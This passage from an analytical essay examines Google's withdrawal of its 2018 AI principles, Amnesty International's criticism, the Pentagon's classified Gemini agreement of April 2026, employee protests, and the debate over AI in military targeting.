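Surveillance law is more developed, at least in Europe. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act bans live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions, and treats other uses such as predictive policing as high-risk. But the Act excludes military applications. Armies must still obey international humanitarian law, so Amnesty was asking states to add to existing law, which lacks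 a specific rule on when a company may supply software that helps choose targets.

This defence of Amnesty has limits. The employees who cited the principles over Nimbus did not get Google to give up the contract. The pledge strengthened their argument, but they had no power to enforce the pledge. A restored pledge would also be less credible than the original, because people would know that Google could delete it again without notice. Amnesty could have asked Google to write the limits into its contracts, as Google's consultants had advised for Nimbus. Contract terms would have bound the customer too, and Google could not have removed them by editing a web page.

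Amnesty's demand was also broader than a return to the 2018 text. It wanted Google to stop developing or selling "systems that could enable serious human rights violations". The 2018 text had mostly ruled out technologies because of their purpose, but almost any cloud service, map or translation tool could enable a violation if misused. Google could not follow Amnesty's rule literally and stay in business. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as how likely and how serious the violation is. Due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles could provide a basis for one, but Amnesty did not mention them in the statement.

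### Other critics and the senators' questions

Several organisations criticised Google in similar terms that week. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that Google's "unilateral" decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. EPIC, an American privacy group, noted in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had acted shortly after President Trump overturned Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which had required companies to share test results that revealed serious risks. Google was therefore loosening its own rules while the US government was doing the same, which strengthens the case that the pledge had been worth keeping.

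The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". It accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive, but asked the company to justify the change and detail the safeguards it would use. This request was easier to meet than Amnesty's demand because Google would not have had to reverse its decision. A detailed list of safeguards would also have given outsiders something to check.

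Three Democratic US senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, asked for much the same information. In a letter to Pichai dated 19 February 2025 (Office of Senator Markey, 2025), they asked Google seven questions and requested written answers by 7 March. They asked why Google had dropped the limits and how it would carry out the oversight and testing it now promised. They also asked whether Google was developing or had deployed any AI that could count as a weapon, could be used for surveillance in violation of international norms, or was likely to cause overall harm. They wanted Google to commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before going ahead with anything that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

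The senators took much of this wording from the pledge, so critics were still using it as a standard after Google had removed it. But the pledge had excluded technologies that "directly facilitate injury" as well as weapons, and the senators asked only about products that "could be considered a weapon". Google could sell target-generation software and still answer no, arguing that the software only recommends targets and something else does the killing. The question about overall harm might cover such software, but Google would decide whether it did.

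Google does not appear to have publicly answered the senators, though it may have replied privately, and there is no sign that it replied directly to Amnesty. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google reverses AI ban for weapons and surveillance* (2025), an April 2025 summary of Amnesty's criticism, includes only Google's general defence of the change. Google published that defence two days before Amnesty's statement, so it could not have been a response to Mahmoudi's arguments.

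Google told journalists little more. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the post by Hassabis and Manyika, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Bloomberg's reporters received the same post. Computer Weekly asked whether Google would place any limits on national security uses of its AI and got no response. A year later, Google (2026) wrote in an update on its AI safety work that the revised principles continued to guide it.

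## What Google and Amnesty did next, 2025 to 2026

Less than fifteen months after dropping the 2018 pledge, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini AI models on classified networks. In between, it withdrew from a contest to build drone technology, reportedly after an ethics review. Amnesty meanwhile widened its demands, and by June 2026 it was asking all technology companies to stop supplying AI for military targeting.

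### The Pentagon contract of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies would help it develop agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Doug Matty, the department's AI chief, said the work would serve "our warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and business systems (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon did not specify any missions.

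The Intercept sued for the contract papers under freedom of information law. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon also hoped the work would refine the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

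Besides supplying software, Google agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, brief it on how US adversaries use AI, and lead seminars on responsible AI. The Pentagon could brief Google on military missions and threats to inform how Google develops its technology. Prototypes developed this way are closer to custom work than an ordinary cloud subscription is, a difference that mattered under Google's 2018 principles.

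Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers clearly show close cooperation, but its purpose is less clear. An autonomous system could be a supply drone or a weapon, and the government redacted its descriptions of the products it later added to the contracts. Google did not comment.

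### Gemini for Pentagon staff and the drone contest

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform that ran on Gemini. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that in March 2026 Google also supplied AI agents for the department's three million staff to use on unclassified systems.

Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. A commander would say a word such as "left", and the software would turn it into digital instructions for the drones. Google advanced in the contest, but on 11 February 2026 it told the government that it would not continue. It officially cited a lack of resources, but according to records that Bloomberg reviewed, the decision followed an internal ethics review.

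The withdrawal is the best public evidence that Google's revised principles still restrain it. In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell predicted that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people directly, but here it seems to have turned down roughly that kind of work. Still, Google entered the contest, and it has not explained what its reviewers objected to. Because it publicly cited resources as the reason for withdrawing, it set no standard that outsiders could hold it to next time.

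### The classified agreement of April 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" in March. A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

Google accepted the Pentagon's wording. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company signed on Monday 27 April. A spokesperson confirmed that Google had amended its existing contract to provide API access, which lets the Pentagon's software send requests to Google's models. By the end of that week, the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, for its classified networks, according to DW.

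The agreement reportedly allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It also includes a sentence stating that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". That sentence covers the uses that worried Amnesty, but its wording is weak in several ways.

Contracts normally create duties with words such as "shall not", while "should not" reads more like advice. The agreement reportedly does not define "appropriate" oversight. Its limit on surveillance applies only inside the United States, so it does not protect people abroad, whereas the 2018 pledge referred to international norms. The sentence can also be read as allowing mass surveillance of Americans as long as a human oversees it.

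Google also gave up much of its practical control. It has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. These filters make a model refuse certain requests, so they could have enforced limits that the contract did not.

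OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said OpenAI's contract also seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the company's models for some kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

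That leaves the word "lawful" as the main limit, and in practice the government decides what is lawful. The US military has killed nearly 200 people in strikes on boats that it says were smuggling drugs. The Trump administration defends the strikes under the laws of war, while Amnesty calls them murder. Legal experts also told Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance.

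The wording of the 2018 pledge probably would not have prevented this agreement, because Gemini is a general-purpose model. But Google once read its principles more broadly. In 2018 it dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract because of them, according to Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind. If the pledge had still been in place in 2026, Google's staff could at least have asked why a classified contract was now acceptable.

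### The staff letter, Google's defence and the resignations

On the day Google signed, more than 560 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that Google could not enforce any limits on such work. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google cannot see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. The employees wrote that the only way to avoid a link with the resulting harms was "to reject any classified workloads".

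Google told the Washington Examiner that it was one of many companies supporting national security and was proud to do so. It said its work covered areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. Few of its critics would object to these uses, but the reported terms do not limit the Pentagon to them. Google also told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. It could also argue that refusing had become risky, given how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic.

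The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, roughly a quarter as many as the petition against Project Maven, and Google did not change course. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly told them. On 5 May, Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) that DeepMind's British staff were trying to form the first union at a leading AI company.

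Several people left Google. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, told colleagues that resigning had become "unavoidable", according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, which takes its title from his letter. Turner also resigned, and described his attempts to stop the agreement in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left later in the summer. He had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but Turner acknowledges that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon.

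Turner had written a 25-page proposal for Google's government contracts. It would have ruled out targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. A review body would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any advice it overrode. Hassabis referred Turner to two senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, never evaluated the proposal. That account is one-sided, and the Pentagon might well have rejected such terms. But the proposal shows that Google had options besides signing the Pentagon's wording or refusing all military work.

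Turner also writes that Hassabis told staff that Google's principles "haven't changed" and that the test was whether benefits substantially outweighed harms. That test appears in the 2025 principles, but when Google adopted those principles it removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. Turner's best objection is that Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of uses it will never learn about. Google could estimate them in advance, but a contract that allows any lawful purpose gives it little to base an estimate on.

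### Amnesty's briefings and its letter to Congress

Amnesty did not make Google a main target in this period. Its September 2025 briefing, *Pull the Plug on the Political Economy Enabling Israel’s Crimes*, names 15 companies that Amnesty accused of contributing to violations of international law by Israel. They include Palantir and the facial recognition suppliers Hikvision and Corsight, but the briefing does not mention Google.

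Amnesty called the list illustrative and preliminary, so leaving Google out did not clear the company. Amnesty may have lacked evidence, since it said it had credible evidence against the companies it named, and little is publicly known about how Israel uses Google's tools. Amnesty also asked companies to stop supplying AI and cloud infrastructure that supports Israeli surveillance, policing, security or military activities, which would cover at least some of Google's work under Project Nimbus.

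Amnesty International mentioned Google's reversal of the pledge again in May 2026, in a briefing on generative AI. *Unlawful by design* argues that companies build many generative AI products by copying huge amounts of personal data from the internet without people's consent. Amnesty considers this a mass invasion of privacy and wants states to ban products that depend on it. It made a similar argument against Google's advertising business in 2019.

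In a background chapter, an earlier version of Amnesty International's briefing *Violations in the Shell* (2026) cites Google's decision and Meta's decision to open Llama to the US military as examples of AI companies moving into military work. It dates Google's decision to January 2025, but Google made it in February. The mistake does not affect the briefing's main argument, which is about how companies collect data and would apply to Gemini even if Google had kept the pledge.

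Amnesty asked ten companies, including Google, to respond to its findings. Five replied before publication (OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Amazon), but Google did not. Amnesty also criticised AI companies for relying on usage policies that they do not enforce, which it said shifts responsibility to users. Google has relied on such policies to defend Project Nimbus.

On 2 June Amnesty International USA wrote to the House Armed Services Committee about the annual bill that sets US defence policy. Its *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026) repeats the passage about Google, including the wrong date, to argue that companies are deploying generative AI faster than governments are regulating it. It asked the committee to prohibit generative AI products that depend on invasive mass data collection. It did not ask for a rule on what companies may supply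 for targeting, which would have followed more naturally from Google's decision.

The letter also discusses an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amnesty found that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions and may have relied on outdated intelligence, because the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. The US regional commander confirmed that his forces were using AI to process large amounts of data in the campaign. Amnesty USA argued that AI increases the risk of such mistakes, but did not claim that AI had selected the school or that Google's software was involved.

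### The joint statement of June 2026

Two weeks later, Amnesty and other organisations and individuals addressed military targeting directly. Their *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the military kill chain. The call covers target-generation software, remote biometric surveillance such as facial recognition, and large language models, the type of AI behind Gemini and ChatGPT.

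The signatories' evidence from Iran was mostly about speed. The United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of their attack, and the signatories cited an NBC investigation which found that Anthropic's Claude and the Maven Smart System had supported the campaign. They relied on press reports and Pentagon statements to link the pace of the strikes to AI, but conceded that much about its exact role remained unclear. The number of targets does not prove that link, because two large air forces could also attack many targets quickly by preparing lists in advance.

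The signatories pointed to Israel's use of the Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy systems in Gaza. They argued that such software makes the choice of targets look objective and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for unlawful attacks. They wrote that Google, Microsoft, Palantir and others "may have contributed to or enabled" Israel's access to data systems that aided what they call genocide, a charge Israel denies. The statement offers no new evidence about what Google's services did.

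The signatories also rejected the usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" who must approve each attack. They argued that the software's speed and apparent objectivity lead reviewers to approve its recommendations without real scrutiny. If a recommendation is wrong, the reviewer can blame the software, and its opacity makes it hard to establish what went wrong. The signatories concluded that meaningful human control of these tools is not possible in their current form.

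This argument is strong against reviews that take seconds but weaker against human review in general, because an army could require analysts to spend an hour on each target and check it against independent sources. That would lose much of the speed that makes the software attractive, so the signatories have reason to doubt that armies would do it. But their evidence does not establish their further claim that no procedural fix can work at present.

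If the signatories are right, the limits in Google's April agreement offer very little protection. It discourages the use of Gemini for target selection only "without appropriate human oversight and control", the safeguard the signatories had rejected. They cited the employees' letter of 27 April but not the agreement Google signed the same day. Amnesty USA did not mention the agreement in its letter to Congress either, and neither document refers to a separate Amnesty response to it. In May, Amnesty International had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about military uses of generative AI, a subject it said it had not raised with them before, and only OpenAI replied.

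The joint statement goes well beyond Amnesty's request in February 2025 that Google stop making or selling systems that could enable serious human rights violations. That request left room to argue about each system. The signatories asked companies to refuse contracts with any military that commits "possible violations of international law", whatever the product. Read literally, this would stop Google from selling translation or aircraft maintenance software to the Pentagon. It would probably also rule out sales to most armies at war, since nearly all of them face some credible allegation.

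The signatories also made broader demands of states than Amnesty had in February 2025, when it asked governments for binding rules. They wanted governments to stop using AI in targeting altogether and to disclose how they were already using it. They also wanted states to stop exporting AI for other military decisions until there was genuine accountability and meaningful human control.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not achieve this, because it would not cover target-generation software. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

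### Whether AI makes attacks more precise

Supporters of military AI argue, as the United States did at the UN in 2018, that it can protect civilians by making attacks more precise. After the strike in Minab, for example, news organisations quickly established that a wall had separated the school from the military compound since at least 2016. Software that compared old target lists with recent satellite images might have detected the wall before the attack. If so, a complete halt to AI in targeting would also remove tools that could save lives.

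The Pentagon's interest in AI extends beyond precision. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* cites the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, which reported that AI can reduce the time needed to find and strike targets and help organise maintenance and supplies. Faster targeting can cancel out the benefit of greater accuracy. If an army attacks 100 targets a week and gets 10 wrong, software that halves the error rate but lets it attack 300 a week will raise the number of mistakes to 15. The army might reply that it would have attacked the other 200 anyway, later and less accurately.

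Which effect is larger depends on error rates that armies rarely publish. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians, which makes it harder to know whether AI performs as promised. The signatories of the joint statement cannot show that AI increased civilian deaths in Iran, and the Pentagon has cut back work that could show a reduction.
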